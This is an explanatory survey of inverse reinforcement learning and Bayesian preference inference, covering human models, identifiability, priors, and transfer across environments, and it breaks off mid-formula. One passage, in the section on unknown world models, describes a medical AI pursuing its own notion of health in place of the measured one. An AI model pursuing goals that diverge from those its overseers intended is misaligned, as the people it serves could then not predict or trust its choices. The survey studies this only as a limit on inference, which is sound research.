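# Inferring human preferences from behaviour: priors and approximate inference methods

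## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose: the basic model

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists study it to predict how buyers would respond to an untried tax. Cognitive scientists study it because people constantly infer each other's preferences. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because a machine that acts for someone needs a measure of what counts as a good result, and people are bad at writing one down. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. A designer might award a point for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring traffic, and deduct a point for each action that does the opposite. That rule leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Once the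 designer adds those, someone has to decide how much delay a larger gap is worth. Recordings of people merging reflect how they make this trade-off, so the designer could try to infer it from them.

*Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of Rue, who can have a peach, an orange or an apple, and takes the peach. Most people would easily guess that she likes peaches more than the other two. They can guess this only because they assume that her choices follow her preferences and that she is basically rational. If she had grabbed a fruit with her eyes shut, getting the peach would not be evidence of what she likes.

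### Rewards, policies and situations

A commuter goes to work each morning by bus or by bicycle. The basic model represents her preferences as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. For example, it might assign 2 to a seat on the bus, 2 to a ride on the bicycle, and −5 to arriving late. The model represents her behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "on dry mornings, cycle with probability 0.7; on wet mornings, always take the bus". An observer sees samples from the policy but never sees the reward function.

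A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these into a model of sequential choice. It has states (at home on a dry morning, at work on time, at work late), actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, the bus might run late one morning in five, while the bicycle never does. Most versions also have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The agent always sees which state it is in.

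What matters for a choice is the immediate reward plus whatever the action leads to. The usual symbol for this total is Q:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

If we ignore the discount over half an hour, the bus is worth 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the commuter, and the bicycle is worth 2.

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and must act on a probability distribution over states. The commuter at the bus stop faces this problem if she can't tell whether today's bus is late. She has a belief about it, which she revises when she sees how many people are waiting. Some actions, like walking to the corner to look down the road, are useful only for what she learns from them. An assistant that doesn't know what the commuter wants has a similar problem, because it cannot see her reward function.

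Computing a good policy from a known reward function is the forward problem, which reinforcement learning solves by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequence of decisions. Arora and Doshi use a definition in which the learner has a record of what the person did and an MDP with the reward function missing, and must find the reward function that "best explains" the record.

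### Bayes' rule with a noisy chooser

"Best explains" is vague, and probability theory offers one way to make it exact. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each observed action as evidence about the reward function and applied Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × product of choice probabilities

Written out for a candidate reward function R and n observed choices, this is

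P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The *prior* P(R) is the observer's belief about R before seeing any data. The product is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with reward function R would have made exactly these choices. The *posterior* is the observer's belief after combining the two. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer must divide by the total over all the candidates to get actual probabilities. This is easy for two candidates but very hard for millions, which is why the subject needs approximate algorithms.

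Multiplying the choice probabilities together is valid only under certain conditions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect reward, not experimenting, and that the person's policy does not change over time or depend on earlier events. A commuter who takes the bus for a week just to see what it is like violates the first assumption. One who cycles today because she took the bus yesterday violates the second, unless the modeller includes yesterday's trip in the state.

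The formula still needs a number for P(a | s, R), and this is where a *human model* comes in: an assumed link from a person's reward function to their behaviour. The most common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × value of a)

Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose actions of high value. At α = 0, every action is equally likely, so an observer learns nothing from the person's choices. As α goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1. In between, mistakes become rarer as the loss in value grows. With α = 1, someone facing two options picks the worse one 27% of the time if it is worse by 1, and about 0.7% of the time if it is worse by 5. Adding 100 to the value of both options doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference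 in value. Doubling every reward and halving α doesn't change them either.

### A worked example

Suppose the observer knows that the commuter values a bus seat at 2 and a late arrival at −5, but doesn't know whether she enjoys cycling. The ride is worth 2 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, so the bicycle either beats the bus by 1 or loses by 1. With α = 1, a commuter who enjoys cycling cycles on a dry morning with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and one who doesn't cycles with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.72. So each dry morning on which she cycles multiplies the odds that she enjoys it by e, and each dry morning on which she takes the bus divides them by e.

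Here is what happens to two observers, one who starts at even odds and one who starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that she enjoys cycling:

| Mornings cycled in a row | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

After three mornings of seeing the same thing, the observers still disagree a good deal. One is nearly certain, while the other would bet at two to one but not at three to one. After ten mornings, they almost agree.

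Ten rides in a row make the method look more effective than it usually is, though. A commuter who enjoys cycling and has α = 1 cycles on all ten dry mornings only about 4% of the time. A more typical record is seven rides and three bus trips. The three bus trips cancel three of the rides, so the record multiplies the odds that the commuter enjoys cycling by e⁴, about 55. The observers then put the probability at 98% and 86%, so the prior still matters after ten observations.

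The value of α matters at least as much. Three rides in a row move the even-odds observer from 50% to only 57% if α = 0.1, but the same three rides move the observer to 99.99% if α = 3. If α is infinite, one ride makes the observer certain. But a ride followed by a bus trip then has probability zero under both hypotheses, so the model fails on the kind of mixed record that real people produce.

An observer can treat α as unknown and infer it along with the person's utilities (the economists' word for rewards). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this on a grid of candidate values. In the bicycle case, suppose the commuter is equally likely to have α = 1 or to pick at random, with α = 0. Three rides in a row then raise the probability that she enjoys cycling from 50% to 78%, compared with 95% when α was fixed at 1. They also raise the probability that she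 isn't picking at random from 50% to 62%.

### How economics and machine learning reached the same formula

Economists worked on this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on choices alone. If a buyer takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the one she took. This corresponds to infinite α, where a single inconsistent purchase contradicts the model. Daniel McFadden's discrete choice models of 1973 allowed for inconsistent choices by adding to each option's value a term that the chooser knows and the economist does not. In 1987 John Rust extended the approach from single choices to sequences, in a study of when the maintenance chief of a bus company replaces an engine. Putting off the replacement saves money today but makes a breakdown more likely later, and a model of one choice at a time would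 leave out that later risk.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem about a decade later. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general problem of using measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, plus a model of its environment, to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave algorithms for solving it. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised the set of all reward functions that would make it so. The set is large and always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's probabilistic version followed seven years later.

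*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions in detail and shows that both reach the same choice formula from different starting points. Its second author is the same Rust who studied bus engine replacement.

In the economists' derivation, the commuter never makes a mistake. On any given morning, the value of each option is its Q plus a shock ε, which covers everything the observer can't see, such as a heavy bag or a friend on the bus. She picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws) with scale σ, the probability that she picks action a is proportional to exp(Q/σ), which is Boltzmann choice with α = 1/σ.

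The machine-learning derivation replaces the hidden shocks with a bonus for spreading choices across actions. The bonus equals σ times the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how evenly the policy divides probability among the actions. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus is again proportional to exp(Q/σ), and the Q values solve the same equation as in the economists' model. Rawat and Rust are unconvinced that the bonus describes human psychology, and remark that it is unclear why a person would care about the entropy of her own policy.

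Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the randomness as error. They also use the exponential formula, but with values that assume the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. This makes a difference only for sequences of choices. Suppose σ = 1 and a state leads to two further options, each worth 0. Ramachandran and Amir would value the state at 0, while the economists would value it at log 2, about 0.69, because with two options there is a fair chance that one will suit the person that day. The same record of behaviour can therefore lead to somewhat different inferred rewards.

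Whether an assistant should step in also depends on which reading is correct. If the commuter took the bus on three dry mornings because she had a heavy bag, the bus was the right choice and the assistant should leave her alone. If she took it out of absent-mindedness, a reminder would help her. The formula fits both explanations, and a single set of choice frequencies can't distinguish them.

### Copying a person and learning what they want

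A system can reproduce the commuter's behaviour without representing what she values. It can count how often she cycles on dry mornings and then choose cycling at the same rate. This is imitation, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, learns a policy directly from pairs of states and actions.

Even an imitator that uses a reward function doesn't have to use the same one as the person it imitates. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, although it may never recover that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of exercise and minutes late. Then the value of any policy is the same weighted sum of the expected total of each feature. A learner whose policy has the same expected totals as the expert's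 therefore gets the same value, whatever the weights are.

Imitation can fail when the situation changes. The commuter described earlier gives a bicycle ride 2 and lateness −5. A second commuter might give a ride only 1 but lateness −10. For her the bus is worth 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, so the bicycle is again worth 1 more than the bus, and both commuters cycle on 73% of dry mornings. An imitator can match either of them by cycling at that rate. If the city then builds a bus lane and the bus is never late, the bus is worth 2 to both. The first commuter is now indifferent and cycles 50% of the time, while the second prefers the bus and cycles 27% of the time. The imitator still cycles on 73% of mornings, which is wrong for both. A system with a reward function can work out a new answer, but the answer will be right only if the reward function is right.

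Only the second task needs the reward to be right, because a learned preference is for use where there is no behaviour to copy. Errors in the reward that could never change a choice do no harm. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

Economists make the same distinction between "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, and "structural" models, which are meant to recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has hardly varied it, so there is no past behaviour under a lower tax to learn from. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the owners would do under different taxes. They concluded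 that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Imitating past behaviour could not have produced that conclusion, which is only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by imitation, then disabled two of its legs, and it failed completely. When they instead used a reward function that their method had extracted from the demonstrations, the ant learned a new crawling gait. The proof behind the method covers only environments with no randomness and rewards that don't depend on the action taken. Rawat and Rust describe 2026 work by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang that relaxes those conditions for readers of serial fiction, but adds the assumption that quitting the story has a reward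 of exactly zero.

### A prior and a human model

Every method of preference inference relies on a prior and a human model, including methods that mention neither. Ng and Russell's algorithms contain no probabilities, but they model the person as a perfect optimiser. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's procedure returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which expects most states to have a reward close to zero. The modeller has to choose the human model as well as the prior, and *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the problem does not supply the true likelihood and that the choice of likelihood has a large effect on the posterior.

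The prior enters the formula only once, so its influence fades as choices accumulate, provided it gave the truth some probability, but the human model enters with every choice, so an error in it can compound. Suppose the commuter gets no enjoyment from cycling but wrongly believes that the bus is late three mornings in five. She then values the bus at 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and the bicycle at 0, so she cycles on 73% of dry mornings. The observer assumes that she knows the true rate of one in five. After thirty dry mornings, with 22 rides and 8 bus trips, an observer who started at even odds will put the odds that she enjoys cycling at about 1.2 million to one.

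## Rewards that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

An observer who had an exactly correct human model and could watch the commuter for ever would learn her whole policy exactly, but still couldn't determine what she wants, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Under the usual human models, behaviour in one environment is never enough to identify the reward function.

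Ng and Russell's zero reward is the extreme case. A perfect optimiser who has no preferences but happens to cycle every morning behaves exactly like one who loves cycling. The zero reward is easier to rule out under Boltzmann rationality, because a commuter with no preferences would cycle on 50% of dry mornings, not 73%. Many other reward functions would still fit the same behaviour.

### Three changes that preserve the ranking of policies

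A reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two reward functions give the same ranking in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

The simplest is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

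*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward from one moment to another. It starts from a potential Φ, which can be any rule that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the commuter can ride straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 at home and at work.

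| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Home to café | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Café to work | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Total for the direct ride | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total via the café | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 10 + 0.9 × (−9) = 1.9 |

Under the original reward, the commuter mildly enjoys both halves of the trip. Under the shaped reward, she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it. Both rewards give the café route an advantage of 0.4, so with α = 1 she stops for coffee on 60% of mornings in either case.

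This works for any potential and any route. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) on arrival at a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, and after discounting the two terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and every policy's return falls by that amount. The Q-value of each action in a state also falls by that state's potential, so the differences between actions stay the same.

*Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The bus is late one morning in five, so a trip worth 2 to the commuter when it is on time and −3 when it is late is worth 1 on average. The average is also 1 for a commuter who gets 1 from the trip either way, and for one who enjoys being late and gets 0 from a punctual bus and 5 from a late one. All three commuters cycle equally often. Redistribution can also change the reward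 for results that never happen. The bicycle is never late in this example, so the commuter's behaviour cannot show how much she would mind if it were.

### What mistakes reveal

Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann behaviour with a known α determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution, and that the same holds for the entropy version of the model. Because α is known, the behaviour also determines the reward's scale. Shaping and redistribution both preserve the ranking of policies, so an observer with unlimited data learns the commuter's preference ranking of all policies in that environment, including those she would never follow.

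Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals much less. Suppose the commuter can also drive, and values the bicycle at 2, the bus at 1 and the car at −3. With α = 1, she cycles on 72.7% of mornings, takes the bus on 26.8% and drives on 0.5%. The observer can work out the gaps from these frequencies:

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/α) × log(P(a)/P(b))

This gives a gap of 1 between the bicycle and the bus, and about 4 between the bus and the car. Her mistakes show how large these gaps are. A perfect optimiser with the same preferences would cycle every day, so an observer would learn only that nothing is better than the bicycle, not how much worse the bus and the car are or which of them is better. If someone then stole the bicycle, an assistant would have no basis for suggesting one over the other.

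One can construct another reward function with the same optimal policies by choosing any new value for each state, setting the rewards of the best actions so that they achieve exactly that value, and setting the rewards of all other actions so that each falls short by any positive amount. Skalse and Abate showed that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine the full ranking of policies only when there is a single state with two actions. Even the set of best actions is uncertain unless the observer knows that the person takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time. For example, a commuter who never takes the bus might think it just as good as the bicycle.

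But the extra information from mistakes depends entirely on the human model. A 27% share of bus trips indicates a gap of 1 only if her mistakes follow the exponential formula with α = 1. If the formula holds but the observer doesn't know α, the observer also can't tell a reward from a positively scaled copy of it, but still learns the full ranking of policies. Far more rewards fit the behaviour if the observer has to infer the human model from it too.

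### When the environment changes

The ambiguity left by Boltzmann behaviour is harmless if the assistant will act in the environment where it learned. The assistant may infer that the commuter hates leaving cafés, but it will still choose the routes she would want. In that environment, the ambiguity left by optimal behaviour is also harmless if the assistant knows all the best actions and only needs to find a best policy.

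This can fail when the environment changes, because two of the three changes preserve the ranking only under particular conditions:

| Change to the reward | Ranking under new transition probabilities | Ranking under a new discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | May differ |
| Redistribution | May differ | Same |

Suppose again that the city builds a bus lane and the bus is never late. The three commuters who valued the average bus trip at 1 now value it at 2, 1 and 0. With the bicycle still worth 2, they cycle on 50%, 73% and 88% of dry mornings.

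Skalse and Abate proved that even a small change in the environment can cause a large error. If the transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single state, the observed behaviour is compatible with reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment, which is as far apart as their measure of distance allows. In the bus example, suppose a punctual trip is worth 201 and a late one −799. The average is still 1 when the bus is late 20% of the time, but it rises to 11 when the bus is late 19% of the time. If a punctual trip is instead worth −199 and a late one 801, the same change lowers the average from 1 to −9. A change of one percentage point therefore makes the bus either far better or far worse than the bicycle, depending on which rewards are correct.

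These numbers are absurd for a bus ride, and the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible reward functions. A prior that makes such rewards very improbable would remove much of the danger, but the information for that prior has to come from a source other than the behaviour.

A similar problem arises if an assistant's discount factor differs from the commuter's. At γ = 0.95, the café route is worth 1.95 under the original reward but 10 − 0.95 × 9 = 1.45 under the shaped one. An assistant with the shaped reward would now skip the café.

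Many methods use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Potential shaping then has to use the average potential of the possible next states, which depends on the transition probabilities. If these probabilities change, the shaped reward in those methods can also stop having the same optimal policies as the original reward.

### Watching the same person in several environments

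This dependence on the environment also suggests a remedy, which is to observe the same person in more than one environment. Let b be the value of a punctual bus trip and l the value of a late one, and take the bicycle's value of 2 as known. If the bus is late 20% of the time, the observer can infer from the commuter's behaviour that 0.8b + 0.2l = 1. Suppose the observer also watches her during roadworks, when the bus is late half the time, and finds that 0.5b + 0.5l = −0.5. The two equations have only one solution, b = 2 and l = −3.

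The environments have to differ enough. If the bus were late 21% of the time during the roadworks, an error of 0.01 in the second estimate would shift the inferred penalty for lateness by one unit. At 50%, the same error would shift it by only 0.03.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this remedy in 2016. In a 2017 paper with Nan Jiang, they showed that an observer who chooses the tasks can identify the person's reward function if the observer sees the full policy in each task. They also bounded the number of mistakes the observer would make when an adversary picks the tasks. Later work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough if the person follows the entropy version of Boltzmann choice.

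Demonstrations from people are expensive, so it matters which environments an observer collects them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithms for this choice with guarantees on how many demonstrations the observer needs. The observer has a fixed list of environments that share one reward function but differ in their transition probabilities. It first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about aspects of the reward that are still uncertain and would affect behaviour in at least one environment on the list.

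They measured how much value the person would lose, by her own reward function, if a system planned with the inferred one. They proved that, after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any listed environment. More demonstrations from the list can't reduce that term. For example, if the bicycle is never late in any listed environment, the observer still won't know how much the commuter would mind if it were.

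The experiments used small simulated environments. In one, each method learned from 100 demonstrations across ten varied environments, or from one of them, and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The worst-case loss was 0.14 with the two-phase method, 0.20 when the learner took the environments in turn, and 0.24 when it inferred a reward from a single environment. Behaviour cloning from a single environment also had a worst-case loss of 0.20. So a reward function inferred in one environment can transfer worse than a policy that copies the behaviour, even though transfer is the main reason for inferring a reward.

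In a maze task, a version without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. When walls block every goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, and the learner can infer that all the squares the expert can reach are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues generated their demonstrations from the same choice model that the learner assumed, with a known degree of randomness. They also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method is best suited to environments that are easy to change, such as a driving simulator. An observer who wants to learn one commuter's preferences cannot rearrange a city's bus service, but can watch how the commuter responds to roadworks.

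### When the person's picture of the world is also unknown

All of this assumes the observer knows what the person believes about the consequences of her actions. A commuter who hasn't heard about the bus lane will keep cycling as before, whatever her reward function is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment without knowing the agent's model of the world. They had AI systems in mind, but their mathematics applies to any agent that maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. The main results also assume that the observer sees the utility of each outcome.

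Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the 40% of patients with a particular blood pressure level, treatment A works for half and treatment B works for all. Every patient then starts taking a second drug that keeps blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure changed. In one model of the world that fits all the data, treatment B would succeed for 80% of patients and treatment A for 20%. In another that fits equally well, treatment B would succeed for 40% and treatment A for 80%. The AI could believe either model. The data limit treatment B's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, and since that range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

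Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative is better in every model of the world that fits the data. This is easier when the new situation was already common in the old environment. With the success rates in the example, the observer could rule out treatment A if more than two-thirds of patients in the old environment had the relevant blood pressure. Watching the agent in several environments further narrows the range of possible decisions. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer knows nothing about how the agent will interpret this, the observer cannot rule out any decision from any record of behaviour.

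An observer inferring preferences can conclude less, because the utility is hidden too. Bellot and colleagues considered a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement indicates health, the range for treatment B's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between them, the range is −1 to 1, the same as before the observer saw any behaviour.

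## Prior assumptions about preferences and tasks

In the bicycle example, the influence of the prior had almost gone after ten mornings in a row, because the two candidates predicted different behaviour. But suppose two reward functions R₁ and R₂ predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer gets to see. Their likelihoods are then equal, and they cancel:

P(R₁ | choices) / P(R₂ | choices) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

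The observer's odds between the two never move, however many choices come in.

### A short road with a toll

An observer records a driver's trips, and on each one she chooses between a short, free route and a long route with a toll. Let w₁ be the value she puts on a route being short and w₂ the value she puts on it being toll-free. The short, free route is then worth w₁ + w₂ more to her than the other. If she takes it on 88% of trips and α = 1, the sum is 2. Recording more trips makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help separate w₁ from w₂.

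Then a short toll motorway opens, and the only alternative is a long, free route. Her choice now depends on w₁ − w₂.

One observer has a Gaussian prior that centres both weights on zero with equal variance. Among pairs that add up to 2, the most probable is (1, 1), because it has the smallest w₁² + w₂². This observer's best guess is that the driver is indifferent and will take the motorway half the time. Another observer assumes that drivers care about only one thing, with an 80% probability that it is length and a 20% probability that it is tolls. That leaves two candidates, (2, 0) and (0, 2), which fit every recorded trip equally well. The 80% therefore never changes, and this observer expects her to take the motorway 73% of the time. More trips of the same kind would not bring the two observers' predictions closer together.

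A single trip on which the features favour different routes is far more informative. If she takes the motorway once, the second observer's odds on length rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, which raises the probability from 80% to 97%.

The choice of units is also part of the prior. Suppose the short route saves one mile, and the first observer records distance in half-miles instead of miles. The data now fix 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the same Gaussian prior makes 0.8 and 0.4 the most probable weights. Length then accounts for 1.6 of the total of 2, and the predicted share of motorway trips rises from 50% to 77%, even though nothing about the driver has changed.

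### Standard priors

Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors for the reward r of a state, depending on what the modeller knows about the task. Up to constants, they are:

| Prior | Formula | Rewards it makes probable |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | P(r) constant between a minimum and a maximum | All equally, within the range |
| Gaussian | P(r) ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²) | Moderate ones, with very few large ones |
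| Laplace | P(r) ∝ exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | Most close to zero, a few large |
| Beta | P(r) ∝ 1/√(r(1 − r)), for r between 0 and 1 | Near either end, as when a few states are goals |
| Ising | P(R) ∝ exp(J Σ R(s)R(s′) + H Σ R(s)) | Similar ones in neighbouring states |

The Ising prior comes from a physical model of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, J sets how strongly the rewards of neighbours tend to match, and H shifts all rewards up or down. The prior suits tasks like an adventure game. Once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked, so states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards.

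The Gaussian and Laplace priors give different results in the toll road example. The Gaussian penalty grows with the square of a weight, so one weight of 2 has a larger penalty than two weights of 1. The Laplace penalty grows in proportion to the weight, so it is the same for both options and for any other split of the same total in which neither weight is negative. When the observer records length in half-miles, the explanation with the smallest Laplace penalty puts all the weight on length.

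The uniform prior still involves an assumption about preferences. If its range is wide enough, weights of 5 and −3, which describe a driver who enjoys paying tolls, are as likely as weights of 1 and 1.

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known policy, several other early methods have unstated priors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) proved that these methods also return the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood. Ng and Russell's separate method for sampled behaviour corresponds to a uniform prior. A version of maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that looks for a reward under which the expert clearly beats all alternatives, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

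The reward prior also interacts with assumptions about noise, since doubling every reward and halving α leaves behaviour unchanged. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) puts a separate prior on α and infers it together with the reward. A companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), fixes the scale with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are positive and add up to one. The observer then infers only each state's share of the total reward, and α alone accounts for how reliably the person pursues reward.

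### Preferences with more structure

Adding up separate weights is itself a strong assumption. Someone who owns a bicycle frame wants two wheels and has little use for a third. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, borrowed three utility functions from economics for a bundle with A units of one good and B units of another:

- Substitutes: u = wA + (1 − w)B
- Complements: u = min(wA, (1 − w)B)
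- Cobb-Douglas: u = A^w × B^(1−w)

Two brands of cherry soda are substitutes, because either will do. Wheels and frames are complements, because extra units of one are useless without the other. Days on the beach and days on a cruise are Cobb-Douglas goods, because they work best in some ratio but still have some value in other ratios.

The form of the utility function affects what an observer can learn from one choice. Suppose a couple picks a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days. Next year they can have five of each, or eight beach days and two cruise days. Suppose also that they always choose what they like best, and that the prior for w is the one Bergen and colleagues used, a Beta(2,2) distribution, which has a hump centred on one half. If the goods are complements, the first choice implies that w is above 0.4, so five of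 each is certainly better. If they are substitutes, it implies only that w is below two-thirds, and there is a 32% chance that the couple would prefer eight beach days and two cruise days.

Bergen and colleagues gave puzzles like this to 480 people online to test whether human observers also adjust to how goods fit together. The substitutes function matched people's answers best in all four substitutes scenarios, and the complements function did in three of the four complements scenarios. But the substitutes function also matched best in two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios. Crude rules, such as picking the bundle with the most of the better good, often matched the answers about as well as the utility functions did. People clearly distinguished complements from other goods, but the experiment gives little reason to think they did so by computing utilities.

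Assumptions about how preferences change over time also matter, because if a commuter's reward function can change every day, some sequence of reward functions will fit any record of her behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) looked for the sequence with the fewest changes that exactly reproduces the observed policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward function can explain it, then starts a new one. They proved that this always finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time, although problems of this type are hard in general.

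They also studied a prior under which the reward at each time combines a small number of unknown features:

rₜ(s, a) = Σₖ cₖ,ₜ × uₖ(s, a)

Here the features uₖ stay fixed while their weights c change. Finding the fewest features is the same as minimising the rank of a matrix with one column per time step, which was solved approximately using standard convex methods. Both methods worked in small grid environments, but this does not show that people's preferences change rarely. If a person's preferences change often, the algorithm may infer a simple but false history of them.

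### Priors from other people and other tasks

Other people's choices are an obvious source of prior information. A *hierarchical* model treats each person's reward as a draw from a population whose make-up is also unknown:

P(population, R₁, …, Rₙ | data) ∝ P(population) × ∏ᵢ P(Rᵢ | population) × P(choicesᵢ | Rᵢ)

The choices of drivers who have had the option of a short toll road show how much people in general care about tolls. This knowledge becomes the prior for a driver who has never had that option, and it has less influence on the estimate of her preferences as she makes more choices.

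Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built a hierarchical model in 2011 in which the data could come from one person doing several tasks or from several people. They tested it on 20 simulated tasks with related but different rewards. The hierarchical model found better policies than a model that inferred one reward for all the demonstrations, and its advantage grew with more demonstrations. The single-reward model slowly got worse with more data because it averaged over different goals.

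The toll road example shows how misleading that average can be. Suppose half the drivers care only about length, with weights (2, 0), and half care only about tolls, with weights (0, 2). When the short road has a toll, each driver takes her preferred road 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that all drivers share one reward sees a 50:50 split and infers weights of (1, 1), which match neither group.

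A hierarchical model avoids this mistake but can still be wrong about unusual people. If 99% of drivers care only about route length, the model starts by assigning a 1% probability that a new driver cares only about tolls, even if she does. Three trips on which she avoids a short toll road raise that probability to 80%. But if her trips never show whether she cares about length or tolls, it stays at 1%, and an assistant will keep recommending roads she dislikes, even though the prior is accurate for the population.

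A model can be called hierarchical even if it doesn't learn from other people. Choi and Kim gave each reward weight a Gaussian prior with an unknown mean and spread, then put a further prior on the mean and spread. Averaging over these unknowns leaves a fixed distribution with much fatter tails than a Gaussian, so large weights are less surprising, but no information passes between people. They applied the method to 1,861 trips by 20 taxis in San Francisco, where it predicted turns and routes better than the other methods they tried. All 20 taxis shared a single set of weights, so the test could not show whether the drivers differed.

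Neural networks can represent rewards too complicated to list as features, such as a score for each camera image, but it is unclear how to write a sensible prior over millions of network parameters. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the explicit prior with a starting point. Let L be the negative log-probability of some demonstrations, so that a smaller L means a better fit. For each training task, the method takes a step of size η from the shared starting parameters θ towards a better fit:

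φ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

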